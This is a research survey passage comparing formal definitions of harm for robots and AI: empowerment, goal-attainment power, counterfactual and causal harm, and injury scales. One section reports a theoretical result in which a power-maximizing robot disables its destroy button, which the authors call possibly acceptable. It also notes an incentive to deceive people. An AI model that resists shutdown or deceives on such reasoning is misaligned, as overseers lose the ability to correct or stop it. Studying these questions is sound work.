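Here r is the state of the world, Aₜ is the action, and Sₜ₊₁ is what the person perceives one step later. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the perception reveals about the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, because empowerment depends on what the person could do, whether or not they do it. For a longer horizon, a sequence of actions replaces the single action, and the perception is the one at the end of the sequence.

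If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can tell apart. A person on a large grid who can step in four directions or stay put can reach 25 squares within three moves, which gives log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits. A long wall right beside them puts 9 of those squares out of reach, and the remaining 16 give 4 bits. A wall too far away to reach in three moves does not change their empowerment.

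Unpredictability also lowers empowerment. If the floor were so slippery that every move sent the person to a random square, their empowerment would be zero. Salge and Polani relate this to Seligman's argument that people suffer mental health problems when their actions seem to have random effects or none. They also cite a later study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration.

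Measuring harm as lost empowerment covers death without a separate penalty. Salge and Polani observe that a robot that breaks down or an organism that dies loses all its empowerment, and they then apply the same measure to people. A dead person's actions make no difference to what they perceive, so only one outcome remains and their empowerment is log 1 = 0. Paralysis and confinement also reduce the number of outcomes. If a robot locks someone in a room that it can quickly unlock, AUP assigns almost no penalty, but the person's empowerment falls immediately, provided that they could have got through the door within the horizon.

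Empowerment does not fall merely because something dangerous is nearby. In one of Salge and Polani's examples, an agent that maximizes its own empowerment tends to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because having that option adds to its empowerment. It does not jump, because it would then have to climb back up. If its movements are unreliable, it stays a little further from the edge.

### A robot in front of a laser

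Salge and Polani tested human empowerment in a simulated room with a person, a robot and a laser beam. The person cannot cross the beam, but the robot can block it without being damaged. Salge and Polani mapped the person's empowerment for each position of the robot. The values are highest where the robot stands in the beam, since the person can then walk past. A robot that moved to the position with the highest value would block the beam without any instruction about lasers, but only when the person was close enough to use the gap.

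The map also shows low values right beside the person, where the robot would be in the way. When the robot is too far away to affect the person's movements, its exact position makes no difference.

The simulation provides limited evidence about injury. The laser acts only as an obstacle, and the simulated person perceives only their own position, so a fence in the same place would have produced the same map. The robot blocks the beam because that gives the person more room to move, and the calculation does not include protection from burns.

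Salge and Polani describe an example closer to injury, a computer game in which empowerment guides a companion character. The companion avoids standing next to the player, where it would block the way, and shoots enemies that are about to kill the player. In one sequence it saves itself first and lets the player take minor damage. It follows a weighted mix of different kinds of empowerment, including its own.

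Salge and Polani use the robot's own empowerment to imitate Asimov's law of self-protection, and the person's influence over what the robot perceives to imitate the law of obedience. They conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need only human empowerment as its goal, because it would keep itself in working order to be able to protect people later.

### How far ahead, and through which senses

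A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. Salge and Polani warn that the horizon would have to be far longer to account for restrictions that bring benefits later, which they compare to environmental laws that limit what people may do now. Surgery raises the same difficulty because an anaesthetized patient can do nothing, so the anaesthetic would look as bad as death on any horizon shorter than the operation.

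Lengthening the horizon greatly increases the computation needed. The person on the grid has five choices at each move, which makes 125 sequences for three moves and about 95 trillion for twenty. Salge and Polani list several shortcuts, such as evaluating only a sample of the sequences. The calculation also assumes that people choose the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to what happens on the way, so it could understate the abilities of someone who copes with an injury by constantly adjusting.

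The choice of senses has even larger consequences for a definition of harm. For an agent that perceives only its position, only mobility counts, whereas for an agent with vision, the views it can reach may also count. By the same reasoning, going blind would not have counted as a loss for the person in the laser simulation. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the choice of human sensors strongly affects which capacities the robot protects. For an economical design, they suggest keeping the sensors associated with "capabilities worth preserving".

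Someone has to choose those capabilities. This is a much smaller task than writing down everything people value, but the choice determines which injuries the robot can detect.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham also want machines to protect people's options, but they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their model, a goal such as "being home by six" is the set of all states of the world in which it counts as attained. Every state has to satisfy at least one possible goal. The robot has a model of how a person would behave with each possible goal, but it forms no belief about which goal the person actually has.

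The person's capability for a goal g is

C_g(s) = 1 if g is already attained in state s

C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)] otherwise

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The expectation takes in the person's own behaviour in pursuit of the goal, other people's behaviour and the robot's. If the world reaches a final state in which the goal is not attained, the capability is 0. The result is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay, which Heitzig and Potham call a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

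Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from six axioms. For instance, capability is zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it is below 1 until they have attained it. The axioms don't fully determine the formula, and Heitzig and Potham describe their final step as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form.

They then combine the capabilities into one score, the person's goal-attainment power:

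Power(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and the recommended value is 2. Suppose a person can choose any of eight goals and is certain to attain the chosen one. Without discounting, each capability is 1, the sum is 8, and log₂ 8 is 3 bits. If each goal takes one step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the result is 2.97 bits.

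Heitzig and Potham use the score to guide a robot, not to define harm, but a fall in the score is an obvious candidate for a definition. The table shows how different injuries to the person with eight options would affect the score, using ζ = 2 and, for the delay, γ = 0.99.

| Effect on the eight options | Power after | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes ten steps longer | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| Four become impossible | 2.00 | 1.00 |
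| Each succeeds only half the time | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Seven become impossible | 0.00 | 3.00 |

On this measure, a person loses more power when every option succeeds only half the time than when half the options disappear, because the exponent turns a capability of 0.5 into a contribution of 0.25. With an exponent of 1, either change would reduce power by one bit. With the higher exponent, a tremor that made all of a person's movements unreliable could be a worse injury than losing some of them completely.

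### The axioms behind the score

Seven axioms lead to the formula for power, and neutrality is the one that matters most for harm. It requires that power depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If feeding oneself and whistling each count as one goal, a person who lost the ability to feed themselves and gained an equal ability to whistle would keep the same score.

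The exponent exceeds 1 because the reliability axiom requires power to increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, two goals with even odds contribute 0.25 each, or 0.5 together, while one certain goal and one impossible goal contribute 1 together.

Another axiom makes power additive across unrelated parts of life. A person who can choose among eight meals and four books has 32 combinations. Their power is 5 bits, the sum of 3 for the meals and 2 for the books. Among the remaining axioms, one requires that an unattainable goal add nothing to a person's power, and another that discounting every capability equally never reverse which of two situations gives a person more power. Heitzig and Potham proved that the seven axioms together require the measure to be the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to an exponent.

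Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of exactly 2 by comparing three situations with the same set of mutually exclusive outcomes. If there are eight outcomes, a person who can pick any of them has 3 bits of power. A person who gets one fixed outcome whatever they do has 0. If a lottery draws the outcome, each has a probability of one eighth, and with an exponent of 2 the person has −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the person as all-powerful in the first case and nature as all-powerful in the lottery, and they want the two scores to be equal and opposite. The comparison ignores the starting state, which normally satisfies at least one goal and so keeps the score from falling below zero.

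Channel capacity is zero for both the fixed outcome and the lottery, since the person controls neither. It is debatable whether leaving someone's fate to chance is worse than fixing it, particularly if the fixed outcome is bad. The score can't take that badness into account because it is neutral about which outcomes are better.

### What neutrality costs

If a person can reach eight goals with certainty, losing any one of them lowers the score from 3 bits to 2.81, whether the goal was to eat or to whistle. A defender can reply that real injuries seldom remove only one goal. If the bystander could reach 64 goals and needed both hands for 16 of them, the broken wrist lowers the score by 0.42 bits. A broken leg rules out far more goals than a split lip that prevents whistling, so it would usually count as the greater harm, even if no one had told the machine that walking is important.

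This reply depends on how the list divides the goals. Suppose a person has seven goals that do not involve walking, and the list includes walking as an eighth. An injury that stops them from walking is then a loss of 0.19 bits. If the list instead had a separate entry for each of nine walking destinations, the same injury would take the person from 16 goals to 7, a loss of 1.19 bits.

Heitzig and Potham recognize that such differences can distort the score and that someone could exploit them. They suggest deriving the goals from statistical data, learned by language models, about what people in general want. They also describe the alternative of treating each possible state of the world as a separate goal. The designer would then influence the score by choosing how many states the model distinguishes.

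Treating each state as a separate goal would solve another problem with the formula: it fully counts any goal already attained, no matter who attained it. If the list contains eight conditions that can all hold at once, such as being warm and being dry, a prisoner whose cell meets all eight has 3 bits of power despite having no choice about anything. Even a dead person could have a positive score if the world still satisfied several of their goals. When every goal is a single state, at most one can hold at a time, so a final state in which the person is dead scores zero.

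The method does not require equal weights. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could start without knowing a person's goals and adjust the weights as it learns about them. It could then weight eating and whistling differently. But the robot would have to infer what people want, which the equal weights were meant to avoid.

### People who make mistakes

The two measures are closely related when a fully rational person makes a single choice. Heitzig and Potham proved that their score, with an exponent of 1, is then never lower than the channel capacity. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which produces its intended result nine times in ten and the other button's result the rest of the time. The channel capacity is 0.53 bits, and the goal-attainment score is 0.85 with an exponent of 1 and 0.70 with the recommended exponent.

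The measures come apart when people choose badly. Channel capacity assumes the best possible use of every option, so a robot that maximizes it would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham let the robot's model include a person's limits. In one version, the person is e^β times as likely to choose the option they want as any other particular option, where β measures how rational they are. Their formula for the best number of options is

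k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

When β is 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. A menu of about 19 items gives them the most power, 2.40 bits. A menu of 5 gives 1.80 bits, and a menu of 100 gives only 1.51, although its channel capacity is 6.64 bits.

The same calculation can reflect an injury to a person's judgment. If a blow to the head lowered β from 3 to 2 but left all 19 options available, power would fall from 2.40 bits to 0.69. The channel capacity would not change, because the options would be the same. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the state of the world, which gives the robot a reason to prefer situations in which people can think clearly.

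Allowing for mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the robot asks for confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, a wrong result requires two errors in a row. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the robot asks for confirmation once. A second confirmation would prevent a few more errors, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit.

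Heitzig and Potham also proved that, in a simple model, such a robot scores higher if it publicly commits to a course of action, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. The score depends on what people believe, so the robot may also have an incentive to deceive them.

### The destroy button

The score has a less welcome consequence when a person can switch off the machine that helps them. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can enable or disable each one. While the robot is running, its help gives the person more power than they would have without it. Each working button adds one more bit of power because it gives the person another choice. The robot assigns a fixed probability to the person pressing each button whenever they can.

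For most values of these quantities, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, because destruction would end its help to the person permanently, while a pause would only interrupt it. Heitzig and Potham give a numerical example in which the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. The robot leaves the pause button working if the person's chance of pressing it is below about one in eleven. For the same figures, their approximate formula implies that the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the person's chance of pressing it is below about one in a thousand per step.

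Here, a robot disables its destroy button to increase a person's power, so it does that person no harm if harm is a net loss of power. This fits Salge and Polani's conjecture that a robot working for human empowerment would learn to preserve itself. The same behavior would fail the off-switch test for AUP, which an agent passed by leaving the switch alone.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. That defence relies on the robot's estimate of how much its help is worth, which is the estimate a person would have most reason to question before pressing the button. They suggest reducing dependence on the robot by making it assume a small, constant risk that it will start acting at random or even working to minimize people's power. With this assumption, the robot should place more value on a working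 destroy button.

The result is a proof about an invented situation with two buttons. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

### Capability and welfare

Heitzig and Potham were inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Sen argued that assessments of how people are faring should consider what they are able to do and be, not only what they own or how satisfied they feel. For example, a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A measure of capability would capture the starving person's loss of that option, but a measure of food intake would not.

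Supporters of defining harm as a loss of power see its main advantage as counting losses that people have gotten used to. Someone who has lived for years with a badly set leg may report being as content as before, so a measure of contentment would show little or no lasting harm. A measure of power would still count the places that person cannot go. It also would not treat choosing not to use an ability as harm, because someone who merely stays at home can still go out.

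Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them from behaviour, so a robot that protects only what it thinks someone wants may destroy what they will want later. A score based on many possible goals protects people against that mistake. A usable definition must also give an amount of harm that the robot can predict before acting, and this score does. Each capability lies between 0 and 1, so a person's losses cannot count without limit, however extreme their desires. Heitzig and Potham add the scores of different people, giving extra weight to those with little power.

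However, counting all possible goals neutrally departs from Sen's approach, which was concerned with abilities that people have reason to value. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach further, listed central capabilities that include bodily health and freedom from assault. Heitzig and Potham avoid such a list because it is hard to compile and a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. As a result, their score counts an assault as a harm only to the extent that it leaves the victim less able to reach goals, whereas Nussbaum's list makes it a harm in itself.

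## Harm as being made worse off than one would have been

An assault can leave its victim worse off without making them less able to reach their goals. If harm is a loss of welfare, a measure of harm must account for how good or bad each outcome is for the person, so it needs that person's utility function.

### Two courses of one life

The leading version of this view in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. An act harms a person if, on balance, they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. An act can therefore harm someone who would be well off either way. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot. The thief harms the winner, even though half a jackpot is still a good outcome. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who leaves a patient sore for a week does no harm overall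 if the untreated illness would have been worse.

Taken literally, the account classifies too many acts as harmful. Suppose Alice thinks of giving Bob a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Alice has harmed him, which few people would accept. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by comparing each act with a default action, which must be specified by whoever is asking whether the act is harmful. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them doesn't harm Bob. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has paid in advance, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

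### Measuring the shortfall

Working out what would have happened requires a structural causal model. Such a model computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody observes, such as a patient's genes. Once those factors are fixed, everything else follows, so the same case can be rerun with a different action. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a as

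h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here x is the context, y is the actual outcome, ā is the default action and U is the person's utility. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. The actual outcome is evidence about the background factors, so the calculation first updates their probabilities. It then works out what would have happened under the default action with the same factors. If the person would have been better off, the difference in utility counts as harm. Otherwise the harm is zero. The result is the average of these amounts, weighted by the updated probabilities.

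Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. In the model, half of all patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. The three traits are independent. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients on each treatment.

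| Patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 500 | 400 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 200 | 100 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |

Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent. With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, and no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The same formula with the two utilities swapped gives the expected benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues proved that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

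The formula also gives the harm in a single case once the outcome is known. If a patient dies on treatment 1, the harm is 0, because that patient would have died anyway. If a patient dies on treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because an allergic patient is as likely as anyone else to have been robust.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight on it. This has the form of an impact penalty, but it penalizes harm to a person instead of distance from a baseline. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

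Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Suppose Alice invests 80 dollars and expects a return of 100, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars, or cancel the investment and give back the 80 dollars. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of 100 dollars into a loss of 2,000. An assistant that also penalizes variance never makes the trade, however heavily it weights variance. It enlarges the investment or, if the weight is high enough, cancels it, because it penalizes market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that penalizes harm instead makes the trade once λ, the weight on harm, exceeds about 12.

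Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to randomized trials and a dose of zero as the default. The most effective dose in the model is 19.3 milligrams a day, and a λ of 100 lowers the recommended dose to 17.3. The lower dose loses 2 per cent of the drug's effect but avoids 90 per cent of the expected harm. Utility in this model includes only relief of symptoms, so "harm" means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug, and side effects do not count.

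### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can't reliably get the same caution from a simpler "factual" objective, which scores only the context, the action and the actual outcome. One example is an objective that deducts extra points for deaths on treatment 2. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that there are a default action and at least two others, and that none has a worst result as good as another's best.

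The proof compares worlds with identical statistics. Suppose half of all patients survive untreated, half survive on drug A and half survive on drug B. In one world, drug A makes no difference to anyone, so its harm is 0. In the other, it saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0.5. Drug B's results are independent of what would have happened without it, so its harm is 0.25 in both worlds. An agent should therefore choose A in the first world and B in the second. A factual objective gives each drug the same score in both worlds, so in at least one of them it allows the more harmful choice.

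AUP and goal-attainment power also cannot distinguish the two worlds, because they depend only on how likely each outcome is after each action, which is the same in both worlds.

The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists but does not show that one is likely. It also won't persuade anyone who rejects the counterfactual account, because it relies on that account to define which actions are harmful.

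Identical statistics are a problem for the shortfall formula too. No patient can both take a drug and go without it, so a trial cannot show who would have lived otherwise. In the example with two treatments, the survival rates alone are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. Telling the treatments apart requires knowledge of robustness, resistance and allergy. When nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit, which is cautious but would make the two treatments look equally harmful. People who study an AI from outside face a similar problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue that an AI's behaviour can narrow down but not determine what it believes about the harm it causes.

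### When something else would have done the damage

The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with more coherent notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* but try to keep the concept usable, partly because the proposed EU AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times and they thought regulators would need a definition.

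In one example, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Rebels in one camp are about to kill all the refugees in another nearby. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces a result before another can. If the default is not to bomb, the refugees would have died anyway, so they are no worse off and the drone has not harmed them under this definition. An agent that relied on this definition would have no reason to spare people it expected someone else to kill.

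Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of utility. On their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below the default level and taking the action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation, from Halpern's earlier work, allows an investigator to change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If the drone does not bomb and the rebels still kill nobody, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is being alive, it harmed them.

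Because the definition compares the outcome with an alternative, it does not count every bad result as harm. Some diseases can be relieved only temporarily, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of full health. The operation does no harm, because the patient would have done no better without it.

The two approaches also disagree about a case involving a self-driving car. The car is on course to hit a stationary vehicle within 8 seconds, but Bob, the car's driver, needs 10 seconds to take over. The system steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default action is to do nothing, the shortfall formula gives no harm and a benefit of 0.5. Using a default utility of 1, Beckers and colleagues conclude that the system harmed Bob, because they hold fixed the fact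 that the car did not hit the vehicle, and on that assumption he would have been unhurt if the system had not steered.

They soften this verdict by calling harm strict only if the person would really have done at least as well under the alternative. The manufacturer can then admit that it harmed Bob but deny that the harm was strict. Bob can reply that he would have steered around the vehicle if he had been warned, and if he is right, the harm was strict.

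Richens and colleagues can also count the drone's victims as harmed, using a second version of their formula that leaves out chosen routes from the action to the outcome. If the bombing's effect on the rebels is left out, the refugees would have lived had they not been bombed. Richens and colleagues regard this direct harm and the total harm as answers to different questions, and illustrate this with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots Bob dead to save him from being tortured to death. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose the routes can tailor the result.

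Richens and colleagues argue in return that the causal definition attributes harm to too many people. They describe a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, so the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier and the first does not fire. If the fact that the first did not fire is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Under the causal definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying put, even though the soldier would have been shot whatever the officer did.

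The causal definition also considers every alternative, which changes the result for treatment 1. Of the 200 patients who die on it, 160 are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived if given that instead. If the default is survival, treatment 1 harmed those 160, although no patient would have been better off untreated.

The causal definition determines whether someone was harmed but not how much, and Beckers and colleagues develop a quantitative version in a separate paper. Checking for actual causes also becomes intractable in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed for questions of harm to be small, but even the aripiprazole example has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

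### Three treatments in a circle

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different problem, which appears only when there are more than two options. Its invented tuberculosis example has six outcomes, from worst to best: death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. Patients start with latent tuberculosis.

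| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance | 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug resistance | 1/6 cured without side effects |

Sawant and Stensrud measure counterfactual harm as the probability that a patient does worse on a new treatment than on the current standard of care. Doctors adopt the new treatment if a patient is at least as likely to do better on it as to do worse.

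At the start, the standard of care is no treatment. Strong antibiotics leave patients worse off if their infection would have stayed latent without treatment but becomes extensively resistant instead. This happens to between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients. The exact figure depends on whether the drug cures the same people who would have died without it, and no trial can show whether it does. At least half of the patients do better, so the doctors adopt strong antibiotics.

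They then compare weak antibiotics with strong ones. Patients do worse on the weak drug if it leaves them with resistant tuberculosis and the strong one would have cured them. This is again true of between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, so the doctors switch to weak antibiotics. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off, because most of them go from latent to resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics therefore fail the test when compared with no treatment, even though each of the two switches passed it.

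The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. It gives saving someone from death the same weight as sparing a cured patient some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recognize this drawback, and they cite the 2022 paper among the sources of the definition they criticize. But the shortfall formula avoids the circle by weighting each loss by its size. For any two treatments, the harm of choosing the first over the second, minus the harm of the reverse choice, equals the difference between their expected utilities, and such differences cannot form a circle. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points in order, all three options tie with an expected utility of 3.5. The objection therefore succeeds against rules that minimize the proportion of people left worse off, but not against the shortfall formula.

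### Expected utility and the people it averages over

Sawant and Stensrud propose calling a treatment harmful if its expected utility across the population is lower than that of the standard of care, instead of making counterfactual comparisons of individuals. This definition always produces a consistent ranking, and a good trial can measure expected utility without untestable assumptions. They add that a doctor cannot know in advance which patients a drug will leave worse off.

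These are strong arguments for using expected utility to choose a treatment, but they do not make it a definition of harm to a person. Treatment 2 raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so it is harmless on this test, although it kills 100 people in every 1,000 who would otherwise have lived. In the tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics have the same expected utility as no treatment, so they also count as harmless, although at least a third of patients end up worse off. A patient's family could learn from the test whether the hospital's policy was sensible, but not whether the drug had harmed their relative.

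The alternative needs a utility function as much as the formula it replaces. Sawant and Stensrud show this with two sets of values that keep the six outcomes in the same order. If the values are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. Changing them to 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverses the ranking.

### Harm over a series of decisions

Most agents make many decisions in a row. Richens and colleagues sketched how to subtract harm at each step of reinforcement learning, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, May 2026) presented a more developed method. It begins with an example in which four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication produces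 29 and reduces that share to a quarter.

Their method gives the agent an adjusted reward at each step:

R(a) = Y(a) − β · HR(x; a, a′)

Y(a) is the patient's outcome, and β is the weight on harm. HR, the harm rate, is the probability that a patient in state x does worse under action a than under a reference action a′. The method estimates the harm rate from past data, subtracts the penalty from each recorded outcome, and then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted data.

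The harm rate depends on how closely a patient's outcomes under the two actions are related, which cannot be determined from the data. Suppose outcomes average 6 under surgery and 5 under medication, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Surgery is then worse for 24 per cent of patients if the two outcomes are unrelated, but for about 1 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

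They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. With β at 5 and no assumed correlation, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 0.08. The treatments recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.38. These figures are estimates, because the data contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received.

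The penalty in this method depends on how often harm occurs, so a slightly worse outcome and a disastrous one add the same amount to it. Li and colleagues also define a version that measures the size of the loss. Either version can miss delayed injuries, because the comparison at each step starts from the patient's current state. If someone swallows a slow poison, nothing is worse at that step. By the time they fall ill, the poison is already part of their state, so the reference action would leave them just as ill. The poison therefore lowers the total reward but adds nothing to the harm penalty.

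### The utility function and the default

Compared with a score based on abilities, the welfare view can give eating more weight than whistling because eating matters more to the person. It can also count pain that takes away no ability, if the utility function includes pain. It separates the losses an agent causes from those that would have happened anyway, as with the deaths under the two treatments.

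Defining harm this way requires somebody to supply a utility function. One based on people's reports of contentment would leave out losses they have grown used to, and a person's own preferences may not be the right basis either. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may be better to use the parent's view of what is good for the child than the child's own preferences.

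Richens and colleagues also leave the choice of default to whoever applies the formula, and that choice can determine whether the formula finds any harm. Suppose a patient with the disease in their main example gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, giving it is the default, and the harm is 0.6, the chance that the treatment would have worked. For a passer-by with no such duty, the default is to do nothing, and the harm is 0.

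Measuring harm against a default level of utility leaves just as much to decide. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who receives no tip can fairly complain in the United States, but not in European countries where tips are not expected. They also discuss a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river, although a gentler rescue was possible. The rescuer harmed her if the default is coming out unhurt, but not if it is drowning.

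## Harm as a list of named injuries

Some definitions of harm start from specific injuries. The drowning woman comes out of the river with a broken arm, whichever default we choose, and a doctor can see the fracture on an X-ray and grade it without knowing what would have happened otherwise or what she wanted from life. To build these definitions, people name the injuries one at a time, measure each on its own scale, or have a machine learn from human judgement which changes are bad.

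### Why the size of a change is not enough

Lindner and colleagues supply the main argument for this approach, although they were trying to improve impact penalties and did not propose a list. A designer cares whether a change is good, bad or neutral, as well as how large it is. A deviation measure based on size alone penalises a large good change more than a small bad one, at any penalty weight.

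Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example shows this for two kinds of waste, and the same thing can happen with injuries. If one robot sets a patient's broken leg and another breaks a healthy leg, any measure that assigns the same distance to a change and its reverse penalizes both robots equally. They add that if the plant could capture carbon dioxide for free, it should, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

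The argument is decisive against penalties that measure only the size of a change. It is weaker against measures of what a person can do, such as Heitzig and Potham's score, which falls when a person breaks a leg and rises when it heals. Lindner and colleagues also accept that a designer can build values into AUP by choosing its auxiliary goals. The designer then has to get those goals right for every state the machine might reach.

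Researchers have described several ways to get the values from people instead. Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the machine ask an overseer which features of its surroundings it may change, choosing the questions whose answers will be most informative. Shah and colleagues have it infer what people care about from how they have already arranged the world. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have it learn a separate penalty for bad side effects, then reduce that penalty while staying close to the best policy for its task.

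### Pain limits and injury scales

Engineers who build robots to work beside people already use a list of pressure and force limits for different parts of the body. The list appears in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. A robot arm that traps someone against a surface may press with up to 110 newtons on the abdomen and 220 on the thigh. The limits double for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. The pressure limits draw on a study in which 100 volunteers reported when increasing pressure began to hurt.

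To stay within these limits, a robot needs only a force sensor and some knowledge of which body part it is touching. The value judgement is in the specification, which sets the limits at the onset of pain. The limits don't cover fear, so an arm that swings past someone's face at high speed without making contact doesn't violate them.

Doctors grade injuries after they happen using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grew out of research on car crashes and runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The Injury Severity Score combines several injuries by taking the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured regions of the body, squaring those grades and adding them. A patient with a grade 4 chest injury and a grade 3 leg injury scores 16 + 9 = 25, the same as a patient with a single grade 5 head injury. Researchers designed the score to track the risk of death, and it is a poor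 guide to how survivors will fare ten years later.

A robot's list of injuries can also come from hospital records. For the ASIMOV benchmark (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used hospital injury reports to generate dangerous situations a robot might meet, then tested whether AI models could recognise undesirable actions in them. This bases the list on things that have hurt people, but favours injuries serious enough to send someone to hospital.

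Lists of harms from AI systems in general cover more than bodily injury. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) sets out the elements of an AI harm and how they relate, but deliberately does not impose a single interpretation of harm, so users of the framework still have to decide what counts.

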